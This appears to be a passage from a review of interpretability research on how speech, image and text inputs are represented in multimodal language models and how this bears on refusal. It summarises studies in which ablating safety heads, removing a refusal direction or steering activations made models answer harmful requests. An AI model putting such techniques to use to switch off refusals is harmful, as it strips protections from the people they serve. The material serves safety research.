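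$$Y = X + \mathbf{1}c^\top \;\Rightarrow\; HY = HX + (H\mathbf{1})c^\top = HX \;\Rightarrow\; HLH = HKH \;\Rightarrow\; \text{CKA} = 1$$

The shift disappears because $H\mathbf{1} = 0$. If $c$ is long compared with the distances between questions, t-SNE will show two separate clusters, but the score is still 1. The version with a Gaussian kernel gives the same result, because a shift doesn't change the distances within a group.

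CKA can also be zero for groups that overlap completely. Suppose four harmful questions lie at 1, −1, 1 and −1 on a line, and their safe partners lie at 1, 1, −1 and −1. Both groups occupy the same two spots equally often, so no plot could separate them. But on a line, CKA is the squared correlation between the paired values, which is zero here. CKA therefore doesn't show how far apart two clusters are.

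Both scores also compare harmful with safe questions *within* a modality, so neither measures how close speech is to text. They nevertheless appear in an appendix about the difference between speech and text.

The low score for speech suggests that the spoken questions and their safe partners have different similarity patterns. In text, two harmful questions about forged documents may have similar activations, and so may their harmless rewrites. This correspondence seems largely missing in speech. That is consistent with each pair differing in its own way, which could make a mean difference less effective for steering. But independent variation can average out over 100 pairs, so a useful common direction could still exist.

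Even this interpretation needs a baseline, because unrelated activations can get a high CKA when there are many more dimensions than questions. For two unrelated sets of $n$ points that each vary along about $D$ effective directions, the expected score is roughly

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{1 + n/D}$$

With 100 pairs varying equally in all 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.98. The text score of 0.672 could therefore partly reflect this effect rather than a match between partners. The speech score of 0.063 suggests that about seven directions dominate the variation, by the same formula. Those could be a few very large coordinates or a property such as recording length. Shuffling the partners and recomputing the score would show how much of each value comes from the pairing. Lin and colleagues report no such check, and they don't give the layer or the number of pairs.

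### Speech and text compared layer by layer

Hsu and colleagues used CKA, without t-SNE, to compare speech with text. They gave four models the same exam and reasoning questions in both forms. For each question, they matched the text tokens in order with stretches of the recording, then computed CKA over the matched positions for every pair of speech and text layers. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.063 and 0.672, which were computed with one row per question.

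In Qwen2-Audio, speech and text activations were dissimilar until late in the network. For speech layers 10 to 21, the highest CKA similarity with any text layer was 0.07 on the exam questions and 0.13 on the reasoning questions. Similarity rose only in the last speech layers, reaching 0.45 and 0.66 at the final layer. This is independent evidence that Qwen2-Audio processes the two modalities differently, as Lin and colleagues suspected. But CKA ignores shifts, so it compares the pattern of activations and doesn't measure the distance between clusters.

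In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, another model that accepts speech, speech by contrast matched no text layer well at first but became similar to text in the middle layers, from about layer 10 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni. Hsu and colleagues compared this with a baseline in which they shuffled the text positions. The rise in similarity from early to middle layers exceeded the baseline by 0.09 to 0.13 across both models and both sets of questions.

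They also computed CKA with one activation per question, which is closer to what a last-token plot shows. This time the baseline paired each spoken question with the wrong typed question. Only Qwen2.5-Omni on the exam questions met all three of their criteria for alignment in the middle layers. The evidence that speech and text align is therefore stronger for individual tokens than for whole questions.

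Part of the gap in a plot may also come from differences in activation length that the next layer mostly removes. In Qwen2-Audio, the activation vectors for the tokens of a spoken question were up to 45 times as long as those for the typed version, depending on the layer. After the rescaling step before attention, the lengths differed by at most 25%. These figures don't cover the last token, but they are a reason to repeat a t-SNE plot with the rescaled activations.

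Similar middle-layer activations for text and speech didn't guarantee equally good answers. Of 1,000 reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 correctly only when they were given as text and 107 only when they were given as speech. Hsu and colleagues measured how far the probability of the correct answer exceeded that of its strongest competitor in layers 23 to 28. On average, this margin was 0.135 higher for text in the first group and 0.230 higher for speech in the second, so the two forms led to different answer probabilities in the late layers.

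They also tried to close the gap directly by adjusting the speech activations in Qwen2.5-Omni to have the same means and standard deviations as the text activations. Accuracy fell from 62.3% to 46.8% when they made the adjustment at the input layer, and to 61.2% at the last layer. It should have risen if the gap in location or spread were what harmed performance, but the adjustment may also have destroyed useful information, so the test isn't conclusive.

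*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* goes further and states that speech and text occupy overlapping regions of the input space in Qwen2.5-Omni. Its first reason is that the model, by its description, passes the encoder's output to the language model without a projector that compresses it. Its second is that training on harmless text weakened refusals of spoken requests, usually more than training on the same material as audio. Neither is a measurement of where the activations lie. Training on text could affect spoken requests because both modalities use the same later layers, even if they enter the model in different regions. The low similarity that Hsu and colleagues found in early layers doesn't refute the overlap, since CKA can be low for sets of activations that occupy the same region.

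If steering failed in Qwen2-Audio because speech and text were poorly aligned, speech-derived vectors should work better in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the two align. Both vectors still raised the rate of harmful answers there, from 42.0% to 58.8% and 52.3%. The increases were smaller than in Qwen2-Audio, so alignment may matter somewhat, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

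## Do text and image inputs come together at the last token?

In some audio models, speech and text align better at individual tokens than in whole questions. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, seem to show the opposite pattern. Their image and text tokens occupy different regions, but activations at one late position can group by meaning, whether the input was an image or text. The same model can show both this separation and this grouping at the same layer, because they occur at different positions.

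### Image tokens stay apart from text tokens

Shukor and Cord fed images, video, audio and text to Vicuna-v1.5-7B, a 32-layer language model, and trained only the connector between the encoder and the language model. When they averaged the activations over the tokens of each input, those for text pointed in similar directions, forming a narrow cone, and those for images formed a separate cone. Image tokens changed less from layer to layer than text tokens did, and the two were still separate in a t-SNE plot at layer 24.

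Text and image inputs nevertheless relied on many of the same weights. Shukor and Cord kept the 50% or 70% of weights that mattered most for each dataset. On a scale where 1 means identical, the weights kept for one set of image questions had an overlap of 0.65 with those kept for plain captions and 0.69 with those kept for another set of image questions. Chance alone, however, would give an overlap of 0.33 if each selection kept half the weights and 0.54 if each kept 70%.

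Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, followed the 1,024 image tokens of PaliGemma-3B through its 18 layers. The tokens hardly changed direction from one layer to the next until about layer 10. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers then fell, reaching about 0.91 around layer 15, which is a turn of about 24 degrees. Text tokens, unlike image tokens, changed abruptly at layer 7. These measurements compare only neighbouring layers, and changes in direction can add up over several layers.

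They also copied activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged 0.20 when they copied image positions and 34.23 when they copied text positions. This contrast is exaggerated because the text positions include the last token, so the copy overwrites the activation the model uses to make its prediction. The small effect for images could mean that image tokens change little between those layers, or that the last few layers take little information from them. The experiments used only 100 to 200 samples and fairly small models.

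### How attention can bridge the gap

The last token can receive the same information from very different tokens. A layer runs several copies of self-attention in parallel, called heads, and each head computes its values with its own matrix $W_V$. An image token and a text token with rescaled activations $x_{\text{img}}$ and $x_{\text{txt}}$ have the same value whenever $W_V(x_{\text{img}} - x_{\text{txt}}) = 0$. In a typical model of this size, $W_V$ turns 4,096 numbers into 128, so at least 3,968 independent directions have no effect on the value. A difference along those directions would separate the tokens in a t-SNE plot, but it couldn't affect the last token through that head's values.

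Shukor and Cord's measurements fit this account. They found that image and text tokens were most alike in the output of self-attention, before the layer adds that output to the residual stream.

### Late vectors that group by task

In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) studied the activation at the last token of a prompt. They gave a model five examples of a task without naming it, such as countries followed by their capitals, and ended with a new country and a colon. The activation at that colon is the task vector. In the image version, pictures such as flags replaced the names of the countries, but the answers were still words.

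A t-SNE plot by Luo and colleagues shows layer 23 of 32 in Idefics2, with 30 task vectors per modality for each of six tasks. The vectors grouped by task, with text and image vectors mixed within the groups. Only food colours and food flavours were hard to tell apart. When the researchers plotted the tokens of the words and pictures themselves at the same layer, the points grouped by modality instead.

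The choice of layer affects what a plot shows. Luo and colleagues examined the task vectors with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer and reads off the most likely words. For roughly the first half of the layers, the top result was a token that stands for the colon. For the next 40%, it was often a word that summed up the task, such as "currency" or "species". In the last 10%, it was the answer. Text and image vectors may therefore look alike in an early layer only because both come from a colon, while a plot of the final layer could group them by answer.

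Both versions of the prompt also contain the answers "Athens" and "Rome", which the model can attend to at the colon. The vectors might therefore group by task even if the model made little use of the pictures. Luo and colleagues don't report a version with the answers but blank images, which would measure this effect.

### Patching a text vector into an image question

Luo and colleagues treat the clusters as initial evidence only and test them by patching. They take the task vector from a text prompt and insert it at the same layer and position in a prompt that contains only a new picture. Only the inserted vector indicates whether the model should name, say, a country's capital or its currency. An answer counts as correct if its first token exactly matches the expected first token.

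Each of the six tasks had 100 test items, and another 30 items were used to choose the best layer for each model. The other tasks asked for an animal's Latin name and the word for its young. The table shows average accuracy on image questions.

| Model | Text examples in prompt | Text vector patched in | Image examples in prompt | Image vector patched in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 | – | – |
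| Mantis-Fuyu | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Idefics2 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

LLaVA-1.5 can't learn from image examples. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 0.14, and the models scored at most 0.01 without any examples. A vector from text can therefore specify the task a model performs on an image. The result also covers two designs, since Mantis-Fuyu has no separate pretrained image encoder and was trained on both text and images from the start. But the average includes some failures. On the words for young animals and on food flavours, patching in LLaVA-1.5 did no better than always giving the most common answer.

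The large advantage of patching over prompting is weaker evidence of how well text and images align. With text examples in the prompt, the models often described the picture or repeated part of the input, so they may have had the task information but failed to apply it. The advantage also depends on the task. On three tasks built from ordinary questions about photographs, with detailed descriptions as the text examples, Idefics2 scored 0.63 with prompting and 0.69 with patching.

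A better test of alignment is to keep the question fixed and change where the vector comes from. If text and image vectors were interchangeable, the source wouldn't matter. In Idefics2 it did:

| Question | Vector from text | Vector from images |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Image | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Luo and colleagues suggest that image vectors are noisier because the model must recognise each picture before it can work out the task. If it doesn't recognise a flag, it can't learn from the example that the next word is that country's capital.

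The task about young animals is the most extreme case. Vectors from text scored 0.54 on text questions and 0.62 on image questions, while vectors from images scored 0.04 and 0.03, respectively. Yet this task forms a distinct group in the t-SNE plot that includes both modalities. The patched layer may not be the plotted one, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that vectors in the same cluster can have very different effects.

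The shared task vectors seem to come largely from the language model. Luo and colleagues computed vectors in Vicuna and Mistral, the text-only models behind LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2, and patched them into those vision-language models. Accuracy on image questions was 0.37 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.52 for Idefics2, slightly higher than with the vision-language models' own text vectors.

The vector can also come from an instruction. Luo and colleagues gave Idefics2 a question about a picture and patched in the vector for a different question. GPT-4o judged that the model attempted the new question in 36% of cases, compared with 9% when they put the new question in the system prompt instead.

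### Why a similarity needs a baseline

The task vectors from the text-only and vision-language models had a cosine similarity of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2. Mismatched pairs of vectors averaged 0.58, so the baseline for judging these figures is well above zero.

A simple model shows what the baseline changes. Suppose every vector has length one and consists of a part $c$ common to all vectors, plus a specific part $u$ at right angles to it. If the specific parts of mismatched vectors are unrelated, their similarity is just $\|c\|^2 = 0.58$. For a matching pair,

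$$\cos(h, h') = 0.58 + 0.42 \cos(u, u')$$

so 0.95 corresponds to a similarity of 0.88 between the specific parts, and 0.89 to 0.74. The agreement is still strong, but a raw similarity of 0.6 would mean almost nothing. The common part could come from the colon and the template, which every prompt shares. Since the 0.58 compares text vectors across two models, a comparison of text with images would need a baseline of its own.

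In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared images and text with the same content and found that the average activations for the two became more similar with depth. They conclude that the later layers mainly align the two. But they show only matching pairs, so the rise in similarity could also mean that all activations become more alike, whether or not their content matches.

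Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, build the baseline into their definition. They propose that a model maps different languages and modalities into a shared space in its middle layers, much as some neuroscientists believe a "hub" in the brain combines sight, sound and other senses. An image $a$ and its caption $b$ should then be more similar than the image and an unrelated caption $b'$:

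$$\text{sim}(a, b) > \text{sim}(a, b')$$

They tested this in LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B with 1,000 photographs and their captions. In each layer, they subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs from that of matching pairs. Matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones. In the middle layers of SALMONN, an audio model, recordings were also more similar to their own labels than to mismatched ones.

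This condition can hold even if t-SNE shows images and captions as two separate clusters. Suppose each image lies at its caption's position plus a constant offset with squared length 100, and any two captions are a squared distance of 20 apart, at right angles to the offset. The squared distance from an image to its own caption is 100, to another caption 120, and to another image 20. Every image is closer to its own caption than to any other caption, but its nearest neighbours are all images. A plot coloured by modality would show complete separation but not the match in content.

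Wu and colleagues also tested whether the shared space affects the model's answers. They showed Chameleon images with two colours and replaced the activations at the patches of one colour with the output-matrix vector for a new colour word minus the vector for the old one. At the best layer, the model named both the new colour and the unedited one in more than 80% of 48 cases. Since it still named the unedited colour, the edit hadn't simply made it repeat the new word.

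This test used only four colours, but it changed image tokens rather than the last token. Image tokens can therefore carry content along directions the model also uses for words, even though they occupy their own region. The constant-offset example has the same property.

### Equivalent content in two notations

SEAM, Tang and colleagues' benchmark, gives the strongest evidence for separation. It has 3,200 multiple-choice questions about chess positions, molecules, music and graphs (networks of nodes and edges). A chess position, for example, appears either as a picture of the board or as a line of letters and digits. Because the two forms encode the same facts differently, a model has to do more than read words in an image.

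Tang and colleagues used t-SNE to plot final-layer activations from the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. In both, the notation, the pictures and the combination of the two formed separate clusters. With CIFAR-100, a set of simple photographs with class names as the text, the modalities mixed. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to form a unified representation when the notations differ fundamentally.

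These plots differ from those of Luo and colleagues in ways that could explain the contrast. They average activations over all token positions, including the image tokens. They also show the final layer, where each activation mainly serves to predict the next token. In a line of chess notation, that token is the next letter or digit, but image tokens have no such text to continue. The text and image averages could therefore separate even if the last token held the same summary of the chess position for both.

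Tang and colleagues argue that a tendency to keep modality-specific information for the output can't be the whole explanation, since it should separate the CIFAR-100 inputs too. The CIFAR-100 result does show that averages don't always separate by modality. But the datasets differ in more than difficulty, because a class name is only a word or two and notation can run to dozens of tokens. Plotting the last token after identical instructions, at middle and final layers, would be a fairer comparison with the task vectors.

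The models' answers also differed between the two forms. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose the same option for the notation and the picture in 44.7% of cases, and the 7B version in 34.7%. To judge these figures, Tang and colleagues calculate how often two unrelated answerers with the same accuracy would agree. With different accuracies $p$ and $q$ and four options, the formula becomes

$$pq + \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{3}$$

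The larger model answered 54.7% of the questions correctly in notation and 47.5% in pictures, so its answers in the two forms would agree about 34% of the time by chance. For the smaller model, chance agreement is about 26%. Actual agreement is roughly ten points above chance for both models. The excess could come from a shared representation, but also from questions that are easy in both forms or wrong options that are tempting in both.

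The difference in accuracy also depends on the subject. The 72B model did slightly better with images than with text in chess (58.6% against 54.2%) and much worse with images in graph theory (41.4% against 64.7%). One plot for the whole benchmark can't show whether the text and image activations are also closer together for chess.

### Harmful and harmless images

Wang and colleagues used last-token plots to find where a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. They plotted layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 31 of MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B. In MiniGPT-v2, the two groups overlapped in the early layers, separated most clearly around layer 15 and mixed again in the deep layers. The inputs in both groups combine a picture with text, and the colours mark only harmfulness, so these plots don't compare text with images.

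The groups also came from different datasets. In FigStep, one of the three harmful sets, the model is asked to fill in the empty items of a numbered list, while ScienceQA, one of the three harmless sets, contains school science questions. The separation in the maps could therefore be partly due to the format of the questions.

VLGuard, another of the safety sets, has its own harmless examples, which allows a stricter test. A linear probe on the output scores of LLaVA-1.5, trained on ten examples, was 90.3% accurate. But its AUC, which measures how well it ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones, was 50.0%, no better than chance. The high accuracy probably reflects an uneven mix of harmful and harmless inputs. When Wang and colleagues replaced the layer-13 activations with their projection onto those of layer 15, the AUC rose to 98.2%. The middle layers therefore seem to contain information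 about harm that doesn't depend on a difference between datasets.

The layer with the clearest clusters isn't necessarily the one that matters most for refusal. Wang and colleagues identified attention heads that were important for safety, mainly in earlier layers. When they ablated the five most important heads, the success rate of attacks using requests that the models had previously refused rose by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 67 in MiniGPT-v2.

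*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares harmful text with harmful images in models including Llama 3.2 Vision. It identifies "safety layers" in the language model that help distinguish harmful from harmless text. These layers responded strongly to harmful typed requests but stayed largely inactive when the harm was in an image.

They then trained extra input vectors, which they either inserted between the image and text tokens or added to the image. The training data included 400 harmful images paired with refusals. With these vectors, the safety layers responded to harmful images much as they did to harmful text. Image inputs can therefore activate these layers, although they normally don't. But since the training rewarded refusals, it may have produced this activation without making the model better at recognizing harm.

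The comparison also changes the content of the request, not just the modality. A harmful typed request states the harm in words. In the image version, the text is harmless by itself, as in "How to make someone become this?" next to a picture of an injury, and the model has to infer the harm from the text and picture together. A picture of the typed request would keep the content the same.

This difference may explain why Wang and colleagues found separate clusters for images while Li and colleagues found little response. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the words "hack into someone's bank account" appear in both the picture and the prompt, so the last token could get the information from text alone. The methods also differ, because t-SNE can separate harmful from harmless images by any sufficiently large difference, while Li and colleagues look for a response in layers they identified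 using text. Harmful and harmless images could form two clear clusters along a direction unrelated to the one that separates harmful from harmless text.

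## Does visible separation tell how the model will behave?

Two clusters in a plot can be separated along a direction unrelated to refusal. Checking this requires comparing the plot with the model's answers. Peng and colleagues made this comparison for three audio models, giving each one 246 plain harmful requests as both text and speech.

### Three plots and three pairs of rates

The plots show final-layer activations for harmless, harmful and adversarial requests in both modalities. The percentages below are the share of plain harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

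| Model | Text | Speech | What Peng and colleagues see in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% | Typed requests separate by type, spoken ones form a single cluster |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9% | 7.3% | Spoken requests separate by type |
| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7% | 19.5% | Text and speech clusters overlap |

Peng and colleagues conclude that LLaMA-Omni's refusals don't carry over from text to speech, and that the single speech cluster reflects this. They attribute the close match in GLM-4-Voice to its discrete audio tokens and to training on text mixed with audio.

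For LLaMA-Omni the argument is reasonable, because a model whose activations for harmful and harmless speech were the same couldn't refuse one and answer the other. But the plot is weak evidence that they are the same, since t-SNE can mix groups that a flat boundary would still separate well. Peng and colleagues also compare the models using two different properties, and a model could have either without the other. For LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, they look at whether the types of spoken request separate from each other. For GLM-4-Voice, they look at whether speech overlaps with text.

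Three models are too few to show which feature matters, if either does. They differ in language model, encoder and training, any of which could affect both the plot and the rates. A coincidence is also likely, because if one of the three plots looks unusual and one of the three models has a large difference between its rates, both will occur in the same model a third of the time by chance.

Results from the other models in the benchmark cast doubt on the conclusion about audio tokens. Of the 12 models, seven use continuous audio features, and five of those have harmful-answer rates for speech and text that differ by less than four points. The two other models with discrete tokens show much larger differences, in the opposite direction. SpeechGPT gave harmful answers to 29.8% of typed requests and 20.7% of spoken ones, and Spirit LM to 56.1% and 27.2%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to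 poor performance on speech. A model that barely understands a recording will give few harmful answers, so a low rate for speech needn't mean that refusals carried over from text.

GLM-4-Voice's rate for speech inputs is also uncertain. Peng and colleagues give 19.5% when they discuss the plot but 26.4% when they compare voices, for what should be the same recordings. Other synthesisers and human speakers gave 24.8% to 25.3%, which fits the higher figure better. If the higher figure is correct, the difference from text is 7.7 points instead of 0.8.

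Clusters at the final layer are also hard to interpret because the activation there determines the first word of the answer. A model that opens its refusals with "I'm sorry" and its other answers with "Sure" must have different activations for the two, so separate clusters may show only that the model refuses some inputs and answers others. The single speech cluster in LLaMA-Omni could likewise mean that the model begins most answers to speech in a similar way.

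LLaMA-Omni's large difference isn't typical of newer models. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-Audio and every open model it tested refused more than 91% of plain harmful requests, and refused spoken requests nearly as often as typed ones. Gemini-3-Pro refused more often when the request was spoken (92.1%) than when it was typed in English (82.5%). If speech and text form separate clusters in these models, the separation doesn't come with a large drop in refusals.

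### One model before and after training

Comparing one model before and after training avoids the problem of comparing different designs. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen-Audio, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio, in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*. Before training, harmful and harmless spoken questions were mixed in the t-SNE plot, and 56.65% of the answers to harmful questions were harmful. After ten passes through the training data, the questions formed two distinct clusters and the rate was 7.54%. Refusals of harmless questions rose only from 1.14% to 2.51%.

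This is stronger evidence than the three-model comparison, but the training acted directly on the activations in the plot. Yang and colleagues took the final-layer activation $h$ for each question and trained the model to produce $h + v$ if the question was harmful and $h - v$ if it was harmless. They built $v$ from coordinates that raise the score of the word "I", with which these models begin a refusal. If $w$ is the row of the output matrix for "I", the score changes by

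$$w \cdot (h + v) - w \cdot h = w \cdot v > 0$$

The same vector therefore moved the groups apart and made refusal more likely. A vector of the same length at right angles to $w$ would have moved them just as far apart without changing the score for "I". The two plots could look identical, so a plot can't show which kind of separation the training produced. When Yang and colleagues built $v$ from the top 12.5% of coordinates instead of about half, the rate of harmful answers fell only to 21.14%. This fits the idea that the effect depends on how far the activations move in a direction that favours "I".

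Direct measurements of the modality gap also suggest a link to model behavior. Xiang and colleagues found that among speech models trained with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights, those with more similar speech and text activations had a smaller drop in performance on speech ($R^2 = 0.75$). The relationship was less reliable when training changed all the weights. For images, *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.78 between the gap after pretraining and the later rate of unsafe answers.

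These correlations make it plausible that the gap matters, but better training could reduce both the gap and the failures without one causing the other. The effect of speech on accuracy also depends on the task, so one general measure of the gap can't predict it for every task. Hsu and colleagues found that all four of their models were less accurate on speech than on matched text, by amounts that varied with the benchmark. But on a set of reasoning questions where the sound offered clues, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text alone, partly because it formatted its answers differently.

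### Readable harm without refusal

Separation isn't enough for refusal, because a model can answer harmful requests that its activations clearly distinguish from harmless ones. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that six audio models do this. They collected harmful recordings that had drawn unsafe answers and harmless recordings that had drawn safe ones, then trained a linear probe on the last-token activations at each layer. In the middle and deep layers, the probes became increasingly good at telling the two groups apart.

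Liao and colleagues also estimated the model's tendency to refuse. At each step of the answer, they applied the output matrix to every layer's activation, added up the probability of words that open a refusal, and averaged the totals over all steps. The result stayed near zero, even in late layers. They call this mismatch the "risk-to-refusal gap".

Some of the mismatch comes from the design. Liao and colleagues chose the harmful recordings because the models had answered them, so a low refusal score is unsurprising. Averaging over the whole answer lowers the score further. If the opening word of a 40-token refusal has a probability of 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, its average is 0.025. The probes may also have used differences in sound or wording between the two sets of recordings. Liao and colleagues describe both measures as proxies.

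Another experiment suggests that the probes did find information about harm. Liao and colleagues trained a small network to read a middle layer and, when it detected risk, switch on extra weights in later layers that made refusal more likely. Unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4% on average, and to 2.6% on benchmarks left out of training. In Qwen2-Audio, keeping the extra weights on all the time raised refusals of harmless questions by 21.9 points, compared with 5.3 when the network controlled them. The middle layer therefore contained a useful signal about risk that the original model did not turn into refusals.

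Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) offer a possible explanation from text models in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They gave three models the same kinds of plain request in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages, but 43.9% in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Khmer. They computed the harmful-minus-harmless direction from last-token activations in only the widely used languages. It still separated harmful from harmless requests well in the others, but the scores along it had shifted downwards.

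Shifting every activation by the same vector can stop refusals without changing the separation between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses when the score $h \cdot v$ of an activation $h$ exceeds 5, and that English requests score 8 on average if they are harmful and 2 if they are harmless. In another language, suppose every activation is shifted by a vector $c$, with $c \cdot v = -4$. The averages become 4 and −2, still 6 apart, but the typical harmful request now falls below the threshold. A t-SNE plot of that language alone would look the same before and after the shift, because the distances between its activations don't change.

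A plot with both languages might show a gap between them, but not how much of the gap lies along $v$. The same would hold for a shift between text and speech. Such a shift could suppress refusals if it had a large component along a direction the model uses, and otherwise it might have no effect. When Aziz and colleagues added the harmfulness direction while the model was running, many refusals returned, and languages with less training data needed a larger addition. The model still answered some harmful requests, so the shift isn't the whole explanation.

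Overlap is an equally poor predictor of the model's behavior. Harmful and harmless recordings were mixed in the Whisper plot from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder derives from Whisper, yet the model refused nearly all the harmful recordings before further training. The language model can separate the two groups in later layers even if they overlap in a plot of the encoder.

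### Removing the direction

A more direct test is to remove the separating direction and measure what changes. Elazar and colleagues used this test to estimate how much a model relies on information that a probe can read, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. Foo and Lee apply the test to speech in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*.

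Foo and Lee used 588 pairs of spoken requests in 14 categories of harm. Each pair contains a harmful request and a harmless one on a related topic, such as how incident responders contain malware. One synthetic voice read all the requests. At each tested layer, they computed the harmful-minus-harmless direction from last-token activations and scaled it to length one. They then removed this direction from the activations at every token position, one layer at a time, and restored each activation to its original length.

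Their measure of the effect is the refusal margin,

$$G = \log \frac{\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \exp(z_r)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(z_c)}$$

where $z_t$ is the score of token $t$ as the first word of the answer, $\mathcal{R}$ contains refusal openers such as "Sorry", and $\mathcal{C}$ contains openers such as "Sure". The ratio of the two probabilities is $e^G$, so a drop of 7 in the margin reduces it about 1,100-fold.

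To check that the result didn't depend on particular topics, Foo and Lee computed the directions without four categories and tested them on the 238 pairs in those categories. They also left out one category at a time, which gave 584 test pairs across 13 categories. As a control, they removed random directions. The table shows the average change in the margin for harmful requests in Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 layers.

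| Where the direction was removed | Four categories held out | One category held out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Projector | −0.013 | −0.005 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 | −3.29 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 | −7.53 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 | – |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 | −4.96 |

Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any of these sites. At layer 16, removing the fitted direction lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, so refusal openers went from roughly 940 times as likely as the others to slightly less likely. Restoring each request's original position along the direction recovered 95% of the lost margin.

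At layers 8, 14, 16 and 20, the position along the fitted direction distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.997. This test used new pairs from the same categories, so it was easier than the test with held-out categories. Harmful requests were about as distinguishable at layer 8 as at layer 16, but removing the direction had about 70 times the effect at layer 16. Two plots could therefore show equally clean clusters even when the effects of removing the direction differ this much.

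The effect also carried over between modalities. Foo and Lee computed a second direction from typed requests, which bypassed the audio encoder, and removed this direction while the model processed speech. At layer 16, this reproduced 0.99 of the effect of removing the speech-derived direction. Removing the speech-derived direction while the model processed text reproduced 0.73 of the effect of removing the text-derived one. Text and speech can therefore share a direction that affects refusal, whether or not they form separate clusters. This is difficult to reconcile with SARSteer's claim that speech offers no workable space for steering, although Foo and Lee didn't test Qwen2-Audio, the model in SARSteer's plot.

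The recordings were word-for-word readings of the typed requests, so the model may have formed something like an internal transcript and processed it as text. But shared wording can't fully explain the result, because removing the direction still had 75% of its original effect with 47 paraphrased recordings.

### What the removal test leaves open

The size of the effect depends on which harmless requests are used. In the main test, the harmless requests came from templates, while the harmful ones had more natural wording. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, the change at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, which was still much larger than the change of −0.03 at layer 8. But directions computed from two sets of harmless requests also changed the margin, by 0.47 on average and by at most 1.89 across eight cases. Foo and Lee therefore call the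 direction "refusal-linked" and don't claim that it represents harmfulness alone. The templates probably also made the near-perfect AUC easier to reach.

The early layers may still matter despite the small effect at layer 8. When Foo and Lee removed the fitted directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01, about 85% of the effect at layer 16. Later layers may restore information removed at a single earlier layer. But layer 15 has a large effect on its own, so the experiment can't show how much the earlier layers contribute. Removing one direction shows what the margin depends on at that layer, which may not be where the model computes whether to refuse.

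In their projector experiment, Foo and Lee removed only single directions and sets of up to 16, so information spread across more directions could still matter. The sound itself clearly matters, since setting the encoder's output to zero lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test with 16 recordings.

A large change in the margin also doesn't guarantee a different answer. Foo and Lee compared the margin with full written answers in five models:

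| Model | Original margin | Change at the tested layer | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

For Ultravox and DeSTA2.5, the original margin plus the change is still positive, which may be why they mostly kept refusing. This comparison is rough because the two columns come from separate runs. The Audio Flamingo 3 result calls for more caution, because Foo and Lee computed its direction from the same 41 refused requests on which they tested it. They excluded LLaMA-Omni because the test needs refusals and it refused almost nothing to begin with, so the results don't help interpret its single speech cluster.

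### Text neurons and visual neurons

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested individual neurons in ten vision-language models. A neuron here is one coordinate inside a layer, read at the last input token. They used probes to rank neurons by how well each distinguished refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. They then took up to 500 of the top-ranked neurons and replaced each one's value with its average over harmless requests. A neuron passed if this lowered the probability of words that open a refusal clearly more than the same change to control neurons did.

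In the first round, 34 to 76 neurons per model passed for typed requests, so most of the neurons that best predicted refusal had no detectable effect when changed alone. Because other neurons can take over when one is disabled, Li and colleagues then held the confirmed neurons at their average values on harmless inputs and repeated the search twice. In total, they found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, less than 0.01% of all neurons.

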